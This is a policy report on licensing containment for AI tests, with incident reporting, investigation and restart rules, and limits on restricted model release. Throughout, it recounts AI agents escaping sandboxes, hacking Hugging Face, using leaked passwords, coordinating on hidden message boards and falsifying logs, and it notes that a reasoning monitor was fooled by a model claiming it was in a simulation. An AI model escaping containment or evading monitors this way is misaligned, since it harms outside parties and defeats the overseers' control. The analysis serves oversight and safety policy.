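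| Weights in restricted storage, with a record of every copy | Makes theft harder and lets staff find every copy in an emergency | Fewer researchers can use the model | Checks the record against the files and the access logs |
| A person on duty who can stop all runs without asking anyone | Prevents delay while managers confer | Staff time and interruptions from false alarms | Orders a stop without warning and times it |
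| Notice to outsiders whom the test could hit or has hit | Lets them protect or repair their systems | Time, and some loss of secrecy | Calls the listed contacts and checks when they received the notice |

Separating the model from outside networks is the most important condition and also the one testers have the best reason to relax. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The company now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and allow only a connection to the model itself. OpenAI requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk code.

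In the invented case, the developer wants realistic software tasks, which routinely involve downloading other people's code. The developer could put a fixed copy of the necessary code inside the test and build imitations of the outside services. The imitations would have to be good enough that the model does not recognise the test.

To prove that the test environment is isolated, a developer should have the model itself try to escape, since a weaker model may miss a flaw that a stronger one would find. Anthropic asks its testers to run such attempts under close supervision and without internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. The developer would have to repeat the test for each more capable version. OpenAI's experience suggests that even a careful check can miss something, so passing it should not excuse a developer from the other conditions.

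Testers should also check the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. A model with no legitimate way to finish a task may look for an illegitimate one. Requiring a known solution for each task would help, though it would exclude problems that no one has solved. Checking the names of fictional targets would also help, because in both of Google's incidents and one of Anthropic's, the invented company shared its name with a real one.

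Each run in Anthropic's four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An eight-hour limit would have cut all of them short, though not necessarily before the harm occurred. Limits on keys are also incomplete protection, because OpenAI's models used passwords that strangers had accidentally exposed online.

OpenAI's response shows the need for a record of copies. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved, but OpenAI found another version on 29 July and had to shut that down too.

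OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a most-severe alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A licence could instead require staff to pause first and investigate afterwards. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 task in 1,000 and each check took half an hour, a run of 30,000 tasks would lose about 15 hours. That seems a reasonable delay for a test that could harm people outside it.

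A quick response helps only if somebody notices the problem. The UK institute stopped its test within about an hour of discovering what was happening, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Monitoring should also not depend entirely on what the model writes about its reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews this written reasoning after a run. It caught the other incidents but would have missed the one that concerned the company most, in which a model uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The monitor would have missed it because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. A separate alarm on network traffic would not have relied on what the model wrote.

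A developer can give advance notice only to the organisations it expects the test to endanger. Nobody would have thought to warn Hugging Face about a test that was supposed to have no internet access. As a partial substitute, the developer could add an identifying mark and an emergency contact to all traffic from the test. A capable model might remove the mark, but otherwise a victim could call the developer within minutes. Once the developer knows that a model has entered someone's system, the developer should tell the system's owner immediately, even before it knows the full extent of the damage.

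These conditions would slow research, as the developers' own repairs already have. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. But much of that delay came from rebuilding containment in a hurry, and a developer that had built it properly from the start would presumably lose less time.

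### The chance of an escape in the invented case

Suppose each of the model's harmful actions has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the containment. If the actions are independent, the chance that at least one of n actions gets past it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The figure of 1 in 100 might come from two barriers that each stop 9 out of 10 harmful actions. That figure holds only if the barriers fail independently. If they share a weakness, so that whatever passes one also passes the other, 1 in 10 harmful actions gets out. The table shows both possibilities.

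| Part of the test | Harmful actions expected | Chance of an escape if the barriers are independent | Chance if they share a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repaired model, stopped at its first failure | At most 1 | 1% | 10% |
| The repaired model over 30,000 tasks, if it is exactly at the legal limit | 3 | 3% | 27% |
| The old model over 5,000 tasks | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| The repaired model over 30,000 tasks, if the repair did nothing | 60 | 45% | Over 99% |

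The other assumption, that the attempts are independent, is also unreliable when the model is capable. A model that keeps notes can learn from a blocked attempt, and several copies can learn from one another. OpenAI's agents shared ways to reach the internet, and agents in the British test used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. If each blocked attempt raised the next one's chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, the chance of an escape in 60 attempts would be about 91%, instead of 45%.

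Attempts can also succeed or fail together. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the containment has a hole which every copy of the model will find, the chance of any escape is only 1%, however many attempts there are. But if the hole exists, all 60 harmful actions get out.

The developer can reduce the first problem by wiping the environment after every task and giving the copies no shared place to write. The licence should limit the number of harmful actions as well as the number of tasks, because harmful actions are what strain the containment. The developer should do only as many runs without outer safeguards as it needs to answer its question. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

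To keep the chance of an escape below 1%, even with only the old model's ten harmful actions, the containment could let through only about 1 harmful action in 1,000. By the rule of three, the developer would need around 3,000 attempts with no escapes to show this with 95% confidence. Few developers would do that for a single experiment, so it would make sense to certify a test facility once and use it for many experiments.

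### Biosafety levels

Biologists already grade their facilities in this way. Laboratories that handle microbes have four biosafety levels:

- At level 1, staff work at an open bench with organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill.
- Level 2 adds restricted access, and cabinets for work that could throw droplets into the air.
- Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, such as tuberculosis. Air flows into the laboratory from outside, and staff enter through two sets of self-closing doors.
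- Level 4 is for the likes of Ebola. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets.

American guidelines call for checks on a level 3 laboratory before it opens and at least once a year afterwards.

An AI authority could certify facilities at several levels and assign each test to a level. Choosing the level would be harder than in biology, where researchers usually know which germ they have and how it spreads. Developers often test a model because they do not know what it can do, so an untested model with tools would have to start at a high level. Unlike a germ, a model could also search for ways to escape the facility.

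High-level laboratories still have accidents, which *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* calls a persistent and well-documented source of harm. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus infected cattle near Pirbright in England, probably after leaking from old drains. A government-funded institute and a vaccine company shared the site, and they had not settled who was responsible for a key stretch of pipe. The developers and Irregular had a similar problem with responsibility for their network.

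### Crops that spread beyond the trial field

Genetically modified crops are a closer precedent in one respect, because they can spread by themselves. Pollen blows into the next field, and a seed that falls from a harvester can sprout the following year. In the United States, a company that wants to grow an experimental crop outdoors has generally needed authorization from the Department of Agriculture (USDA).

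The permits set physical conditions. In 2003, USDA tightened its rules for crops engineered to produce medicines. A company that let such corn pollinate freely had to grow it at least a mile from other corn, leave 50 feet of unplanted ground around the plot, and use separate planting and harvesting machines. Officials planned to inspect each site five times during the growing season and twice the next year. Most ordinary engineered crops went through a faster notification procedure, in which the company promised to meet general standards, such as leaving behind no plants that could persist.

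USDA's inspector general audited the system in 2005 and found that the department lacked basic information about trials it had allowed, sometimes including where the fields were. The department did not review companies' containment plans for trials under the notification procedure, and its inspectors had missed some required visits. Two large harvests of medicine-producing crops had been in storage for more than a year without the department's knowledge. Even sensible permit conditions therefore gave little assurance that companies had followed them. An authority licensing AI tests would at least need to know where each model is running and have enough inspectors to visit.

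Even a small leak can be expensive. In August 2006, USDA announced that traces of LLRICE601, one of the LibertyLink rice varieties engineered to survive a weedkiller, had turned up in the American long-grain rice supply. The variety had been in field trials from 1998 to 2001, and its developer had never sought permission to sell it. Officials said it posed no danger to health, but Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice and the European Union demanded tests. Prices fell, and farmers who had never planted the variety lost money.

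Bayer, which had bought the company that ran the trials, agreed in 2011 to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 farmers. A study for Greenpeace, which opposes such crops, estimated the worldwide cost at $741 million to $1.285 billion. USDA investigated for more than a year and took no enforcement action. It could not establish whether the rice had spread through pollen or a seed mix-up, partly because old records were missing.

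At least five years passed between the last trial and the discovery, so an AI developer should keep complete records long after a test ends. Anthropic could identify its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. The developer also needs to be able to pay for any harm the test causes. Bayer's settlement was 150 times the $5 million of insurance that California required for testing automated cars. For an AI test, the authority could base the required insurance on the worst credible outcome in the application, although a small developer might struggle to find an insurer.

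## Reporting incidents and stopping a test

California already had an incident-reporting law when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a frontier developer must report:

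- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law sets the scale at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke does not count.

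Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that only the rule on deception could cover the Hugging Face hack, and they doubt that it does. The models may have deceived OpenAI, and nobody designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. But the hack injured no one and did limited financial damage, so it is hard to connect to a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. Developers also often have to investigate before they can tell whether a model was deceptive, and a report would be most useful before then.

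Theft is another gap. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt.

### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty | Test of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for an imminent risk | $1 million per violation | Covered, if the event meets the definition |
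| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for an imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority for an imminent risk | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations | Covered, if the event meets the definition |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Disputed |
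| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The same kinds of harm from a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Set by national law | Covered in real-world tests under Article 60, but not for a model on its own |

The New York law is not yet in force, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The penalties in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, and it starts earlier because a developer must act once it has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if it is not certain. The shorter deadline does not help with events that fall outside the definition of an incident, which is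 identical in both states.

SB 53 also has a weakness in its penalties. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the fine for failing to do so applies only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller company that trained a frontier model could ignore the duty without being fined.

In the EU, a voluntary code of practice adds detail to Article 55. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and the code explicitly includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. This is closer to what went wrong in 2026 than anything in the American laws. Whether Article 55 covers tests of unreleased models is still disputed. Article 73 will matter little until the main rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

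SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous unreleased model before an incident. But developers have to summarise only the assessments they have made. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty gives companies a reason to assess less, or less rigorously, unless the law sets a minimum.

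### Who reads the reports, and what Congress might add

California's incident reports go through a confidential portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. The public can also use the portal. The state must publish an anonymised yearly summary from January 2027, and until then it is hard to know how well the system works. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

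New York's office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, so three small offices may soon receive reports about the same few companies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

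Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced on 25 June 2026, would go further than the state laws. It would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The department would also decide which models the law covers and consult developers on the thresholds. Developers would have to report a dangerous capability even if it had harmed no one, which is a clear improvement on SB 53.

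OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The FRONTIER Act could prevent that, because it would stop states from adding new incident-reporting duties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

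### Reports for a test licence

An authority that licenses a test already knows what the developer plans to do, so it can ask for reports that fit the plan. The scheme below is a suggestion.

The developer would have 24 hours to send a short notice of any event listed in the licence, such as contact with an outside computer. The 24 hours would start when anyone working on the test, including an outside contractor, first learned of facts that suggested such an event. If the developer could show within that time that no such event had happened, it would not need to send the notice.

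The event that starts a reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. OpenAI did not connect its models with the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, so a 15-day deadline starting then would have expired on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. But one of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. A report within 24 hours of that would have reached an official about six weeks before the attack. The official might have misjudged it, as OpenAI's own staff misjudged later warnings, but could still have asked why a test that was supposed to be isolated had internet access.

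A fuller account would follow after 15 days, with a final version within 60. Under SB 53, a report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list further questions that outsiders needed answered in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, which safeguards were off, what prompts and incentives the models had, whether anything similar had happened before, and how long it took to notice and stop the breach.

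Voluntary incident reports can leave out details such as the prompt. OpenAI's 37-page report, published on 26 August, omitted the specific prompt that its researchers gave the models, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An authority could make the prompt a required field on its incident report form.

Near misses should be reportable because they are more common than escapes and involve many of the same faults. With two independent barriers like those in the invented case, about ten actions would get past the first barrier for every one that got past both. But if the barriers share a weakness, the absence of near misses offers little reassurance.

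Each month the developer would also report totals for each version of the model: tasks attempted, harmful actions attempted, actions that passed each barrier, false alarms, stops, and hours when the monitoring was not working. The number of tasks is needed to work out how often the model attempts harmful actions. The old model in the invented case should attempt ten in 5,000 tasks. Ten in 500 would mean that it had become ten times as likely to attempt one.

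The developer would have to keep complete logs, including the time of every action, on a separate machine that the model cannot reach. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the Hugging Face attack, the transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and most had small gaps. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published safety documents for five years. Keeping test logs for ten years would be safer, because the experimental rice turned up in the food supply about five years after its last field trial.

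### Too few reports or too many

Drug regulators have had both gene-therapy teams that reported too little and cancer trials that reported too much. The numbers in the invented case show how easily an AI authority could also receive too many reports.

At 1 false alarm per 1,000 tasks, the planned 35,000 tasks would produce about 35 false alarms, and the old model would make about ten harmful attempts. An authority that wanted a separate report on each would receive about 45 reports from this test. If it supervised 20 such tests a month and spent half an hour on each report, it would need 450 hours a month, or about three full-time staff. They would spend most of that time reading about false alarms and a fault the authority already knew of.

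If the authority asked only about actions that got past the first barrier, it would expect about one report per test from the old model, or 20 a month, which officials could read closely. But they could miss a pattern in the blocked attempts if they saw only the totals. For example, if all ten blocked attempts used the same route, the containment might depend on one setting. The authority could reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the events that the developer only counts.

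| Event in the invented case | What happens to the test | Report |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags a harmless action | It resumes once staff have checked | Counted in the monthly total |
| The old model attempts a harmful action of the known kind, and the first barrier blocks it | It continues | Counted |
| The repaired model makes its first harmful attempt of the known kind, and the first barrier blocks it | The first stage ends, as the plan provides | Counted, and included in the results of that stage |
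| Monitoring fails for 20 minutes, but the logs show nothing harmful | It pauses until monitoring works again | Near-miss report within five working days |
| Either model does something harmful of a kind that the application did not predict | All runs stop | Notice within 24 hours |
| An action passes the first barrier, and the second blocks it | All runs stop | Notice within 24 hours, as a near miss |
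| Either model reaches a computer outside the test | All runs stop | Immediate notice to the computer's owner, and to the authority within 24 hours |

The repaired model's first failure is bad news for the developer but no emergency, because finding such failures is the purpose of the test.

### Who checks the developer's account

According to OpenAI, its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face incident, with help from outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood produced the most independent public account, and its terms show what a developer may concede when the law doesn't require it.

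On 29 July, the two organisations agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the models' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of one of its models for the analysis.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. Under the agreement, the investigation also did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

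OpenAI gave the investigators generous access to data by industry standards. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts, which it said were unredacted, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model that led the attack, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

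That last restriction mattered. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion. It later provided 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. The original plan of two days on site would have produced a much weaker account.

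OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators could still state whether the redactions mattered, and they said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. One of the redactions they noted covered how the main model was trained and used. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

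METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader who commented on METR's post was less impressed with OpenAI and wanted access and editorial independence like those of American crash investigators. Both views are reasonable. The investigation revealed a great deal about the agents, but it did not cover the safeguards and repairs, so an official could not have used it to decide whether to let the tests restart.

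The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. METR wants more than it got, with outsiders leading or reviewing the investigations of the worst incidents and able to run the models and analyse the training data.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October 2026, shows why outsiders need to see unredacted material. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect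 a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A test licence could settle the terms of an investigation before anything goes wrong, when the developer still needs permission and so has a reason to agree. The authority would choose and pay the investigators, who could examine any period and any safeguard, run the model under containment, copy the logs themselves and interview anyone involved. The developer could ask to withhold trade secrets and details of working attacks from the published report, but the authority would decide. Such investigations would be expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for escapes and for incidents where an account does not match the logs.

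### When the test stops

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not give the office that receives incident reports the power to stop a test. Governor Kathy Hochul has said New York could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", Spangler reports, but that would be useful only if someone had decided when to use it.

Developers sometimes stop work voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after the model reached a threshold for dangerous cyberattack abilities, until stronger security controls were in place. That was sensible, but the company decided for itself when the controls were strong enough to continue.

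A licence should fix its automatic triggers in advance. Contact with an outside computer is the easiest trigger to write. A trigger based on the rate of harmful actions is harder to set because the number of such actions varies by chance. The table compares two possible limits for the old model's 5,000 tasks in the invented case, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Stop when the old model reaches | Chance of stopping if its rate is still 1 in 500 | Chance of stopping if its rate has doubled | Chance of stopping if its rate has tripled |
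|---|---|---|---|
| 16 harmful attempts | 5% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 20 harmful attempts | 0.3% | 53% | 98% |

The lower limit seems better here. It would needlessly interrupt about 1 test in 20, delaying it by a few days, while the higher limit would miss nearly half the cases in which the model had become twice as dangerous.

Stopping whenever an action passes the first barrier would be more disruptive. If that barrier lets through 1 harmful action in 10, the old model's ten attempts have about a 65% chance of stopping the test at least once. Developers would complain, with some justification, that the second barrier had worked, but until they find out why the first one failed, they have only one barrier they can trust. A developer that wanted fewer interruptions could build a better first barrier. If it let through 1 in 100, the chance of a stop would fall to about 10%.

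The authority also needs the power to impose a hold itself, since some dangers will not match any trigger. It might learn from another developer that a testing company's network was faulty. The authority should have to give written reasons within a few days, but it should not have to prove that the test is dangerous. As in drug trials, having too little information to judge the risk should be sufficient grounds for a hold.

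### Who has to justify a restart

After a false alarm or a short monitoring failure, the developer could restart on its own and record why. After an action had passed a barrier, or after a hold, it would need the authority's express permission and would bear the burden of proof, because it has the logs and the engineers. If it cannot explain how the model got through the barrier, it does not know whether the repair worked. When OpenAI restarted its tests in July, its models were back online by the next day.

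The application to restart could be short. In it, the developer would identify the cause, show that the same model, inside an additional layer of containment, could no longer use that route, and confirm that it had warned everyone affected and cancelled any passwords or accounts the model had obtained. The developer would begin with only a few runs, which staff would watch live.

If the developer bears the burden of proof, officials could stall by repeatedly asking for more experiments, and a small company might run out of money. The authority should therefore have to answer within, say, ten working days. If it missed the deadline, the case would go to the same outside panel that decides late licence applications, and the test would stay stopped in the meantime.

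### Protecting people who speak up

The authority will not learn everything from logs and inspections, so it also needs to hear from people inside the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

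These protections are strong, but they cover only a small group of employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains the test network and notices an open connection might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still help. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists employee protections as a feature of SB 53 that New York's law lacks.

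A test licence should protect anyone working on the test, including contractors, who reports a breach of its conditions. In several of the 2026 incidents, the people best placed to notice the fault worked for an outside testing company. A reasonable belief that someone had broken a licence condition should be enough to qualify for protection, since few of the people working on a test could judge whether the breach might lead to a catastrophe. The licence should also protect the person on duty for stopping a test in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false. Otherwise, that person may hesitate to stop the next test.

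### Whether penalties discourage disclosure

Developers have a stronger incentive to keep quiet about incidents when reporting them would do the company more harm. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena argue that voluntary disclosure exposes open companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general announced an investigation.

If the penalty for concealment is too small, a developer can save money on average by hiding an escape. Suppose reporting an escape leads to a hold that costs the developer $10 million, while a hidden escape has a 1 in 5 chance of being discovered, which would bring the same hold plus a penalty for concealment. Hiding the escape is then cheaper on average unless the penalty exceeds $40 million. If the authority also fines developers $10 million for the escape itself, that threshold rises to $80 million.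 SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would make little difference in either case. Real companies also care about their reputations and about being honest, but it would be unwise to design a licence that depended on this.

The objection is therefore a good argument against heavy fines for accidents, but not against heavy penalties for hiding them. American aviation has long made this distinction. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

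An AI authority could likewise promise not to fine a developer for an escape it reported promptly, provided it had met the licence conditions. A developer that had knowingly left a barrier off would get no such promise, and victims could still claim compensation in both cases. If a developer deliberately concealed an escape, the authority should be able to revoke all of its test licences. A ban on testing would cost a frontier developer far more than most fines, as losing its permits cost Cruise. Better detection would also reduce the penalty needed to deter concealment. If the chance of discovering a hidden escape rose from 1 in 5 to 1 in 2, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough in the first example.

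## Ending the licence and preventing use beyond the test

A developer can contain a test well, report every incident and still end up using the test model for ordinary business. A model worth testing is usually also useful, and each small extension of the test looks reasonable to the people who want it.

Use beyond the test can begin in the developer's own offices, when an engineer watching the test sees the model write good code and gives it a real bug to fix. Trials with outside customers grow because other companies ask to join. Renewals become routine because an official who approved a test in January and refused to renew it in July would have to explain why the same test had become too dangerous. A licence for a model "and its updates" can end up covering a much more capable system that no official has examined.

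### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to everyone. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. No law required a licence for this, and Anthropic presented the programme as a way to protect software, not as a test of the model. But the programme shows how selected access can develop once it begins.

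According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company put an early version of the model into widespread internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's systems. Anthropic announced its outside partners six weeks later. It also reports in the system card that it came to use the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models had.

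Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out the terms for outsiders on 7 April. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software could use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free credits. After the credits, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The programme had no end date, and Anthropic intended it "to grow in scope and continue for many months".

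| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | Early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | About 50 outside organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations, once the new ones met security requirements | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public, with safeguards; vetted partners, with fewer | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for partners |
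| Late June, after a government order had suspended all access | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies | Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | Business customers of Claude Security, a product that scans code | Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security teams that applied and qualified | Mythos 5.1 and "new models moving forward" |
| 30 November | Verified security teams in the American public sector | Mythos 5.2 |

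The number of outside organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos model grew fourfold in eight weeks. At the end of April, the White House had opposed a smaller increase, to about 120, partly for security reasons, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic added 150 organisations in June but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

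Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access to the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced the programme.

The later steps made access more routine. Claude Security was in public beta for business customers when it began to run on Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. In November, Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 on a government version of Amazon's cloud, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). In under eight months, a programme for about 50 chosen organisations had opened to applications from any security team and was offering a model that did not exist when the programme began.

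If a law had required robust safeguards against misuse before release, Mythos Preview would have failed, because Anthropic admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for general access. A test licence could still have let some of the April partners run the model on their own software for three months to find out how often it attacked something outside its target and whether the monitoring caught misuse. The restriction to cybersecurity and Anthropic's promise to report publicly within 90 days would both have suited such a licence.

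The licence would have barred everyday use by Anthropic's staff, paid access, the June expansion without a new decision, and the move to later models. It would also have prevented much of the programme's benefit. Anthropic said that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The programme's purpose was to find those flaws, and a test licence is the wrong permission for that. Drug law has separate rules for expanded access. A legislator who wants defenders to have a dangerous model early should likewise create a permit for limited release and have the officials who decide on releases grant it. If the law treated such a programme as a test, the developer could avoid the release requirement for as long as the programme stayed popular.

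### Limits on a licence and how they can fail

A fixed end date is the easiest limit to check. It works best if the model's access keys expire on that date, so that nobody has to decide to switch the model off. However, a test that lost three weeks to repairs, for example, may need longer, and officials who have extended a few such tests may start to extend the rest by habit.

A cap on tasks limits how often the model can do harm, and a cap on users limits how many people come to depend on it. Both are easy to evade if the units are vague, since one "user" may be a charity with two employees or a bank with 200,000, and one "task" may last a minute or a week. At Anthropic's April price, $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens of output, so a cap of 50 organisations would have done little to limit how much the model did. Capping total running time as well would be better. The authority should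 also be able to adjust these caps, whereas only Congress can raise the limit on exempted vehicles.

A ban on sale and paid use removes the most obvious reason to prolong a test, but a test model can be valuable even when no one pays for it. The Glasswing partners started on free credits, and a company that uses its own model for coding has no customer to charge. Since the law on internal deployment has gaps, the licence itself should forbid the developer to rely on the model's output in ordinary work. Inspectors could check by comparing the company's code with the test logs, though they could miss code that an engineer has rewritten or an idea the engineer has remembered. The ban on sale and paid use is hardest on small developers, which may need customers to share the cost. They could have an exception like the one in drug law, which lets a sponsor recover its direct costs with permission.

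Public registration would let outsiders notice a test that never ends. Each entry could give the developer, the model version, the purpose, the dates, the number of users and every renewal. It should probably leave out the users' names, because thieves could use a list of organisations with access to a dangerous model to choose targets. But nobody may read the register. Richardson-Merrell's thalidomide "investigation", which involved over 1,000 doctors, might have stood out in a register, but only if somebody had asked why it needed so many.

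To keep renewals from becoming routine, the authority could require new evidence for each one. The developer would report what it has learned, what it still doesn't know and how many more tasks it needs to find out. In the invented case, 30,000 clean tasks would answer the question, so the licence would not need renewing. But research nearly always raises further questions, which a developer could use to justify keeping its model running. Officials who took no part in the earlier decisions should therefore decide any second renewal, and after that the developer should have to submit a complete new application.

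### When a changed model needs a new application

A licence should also require a new application after a material change to the model, but "material" is hard to define. Version names are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* calls Mythos 5 "the latest update for Mythos Preview", so a licence for the preview and its updates might have covered Mythos 5. Even a small change in version number can come with a large change in capability. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on one cybersecurity benchmark, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%.

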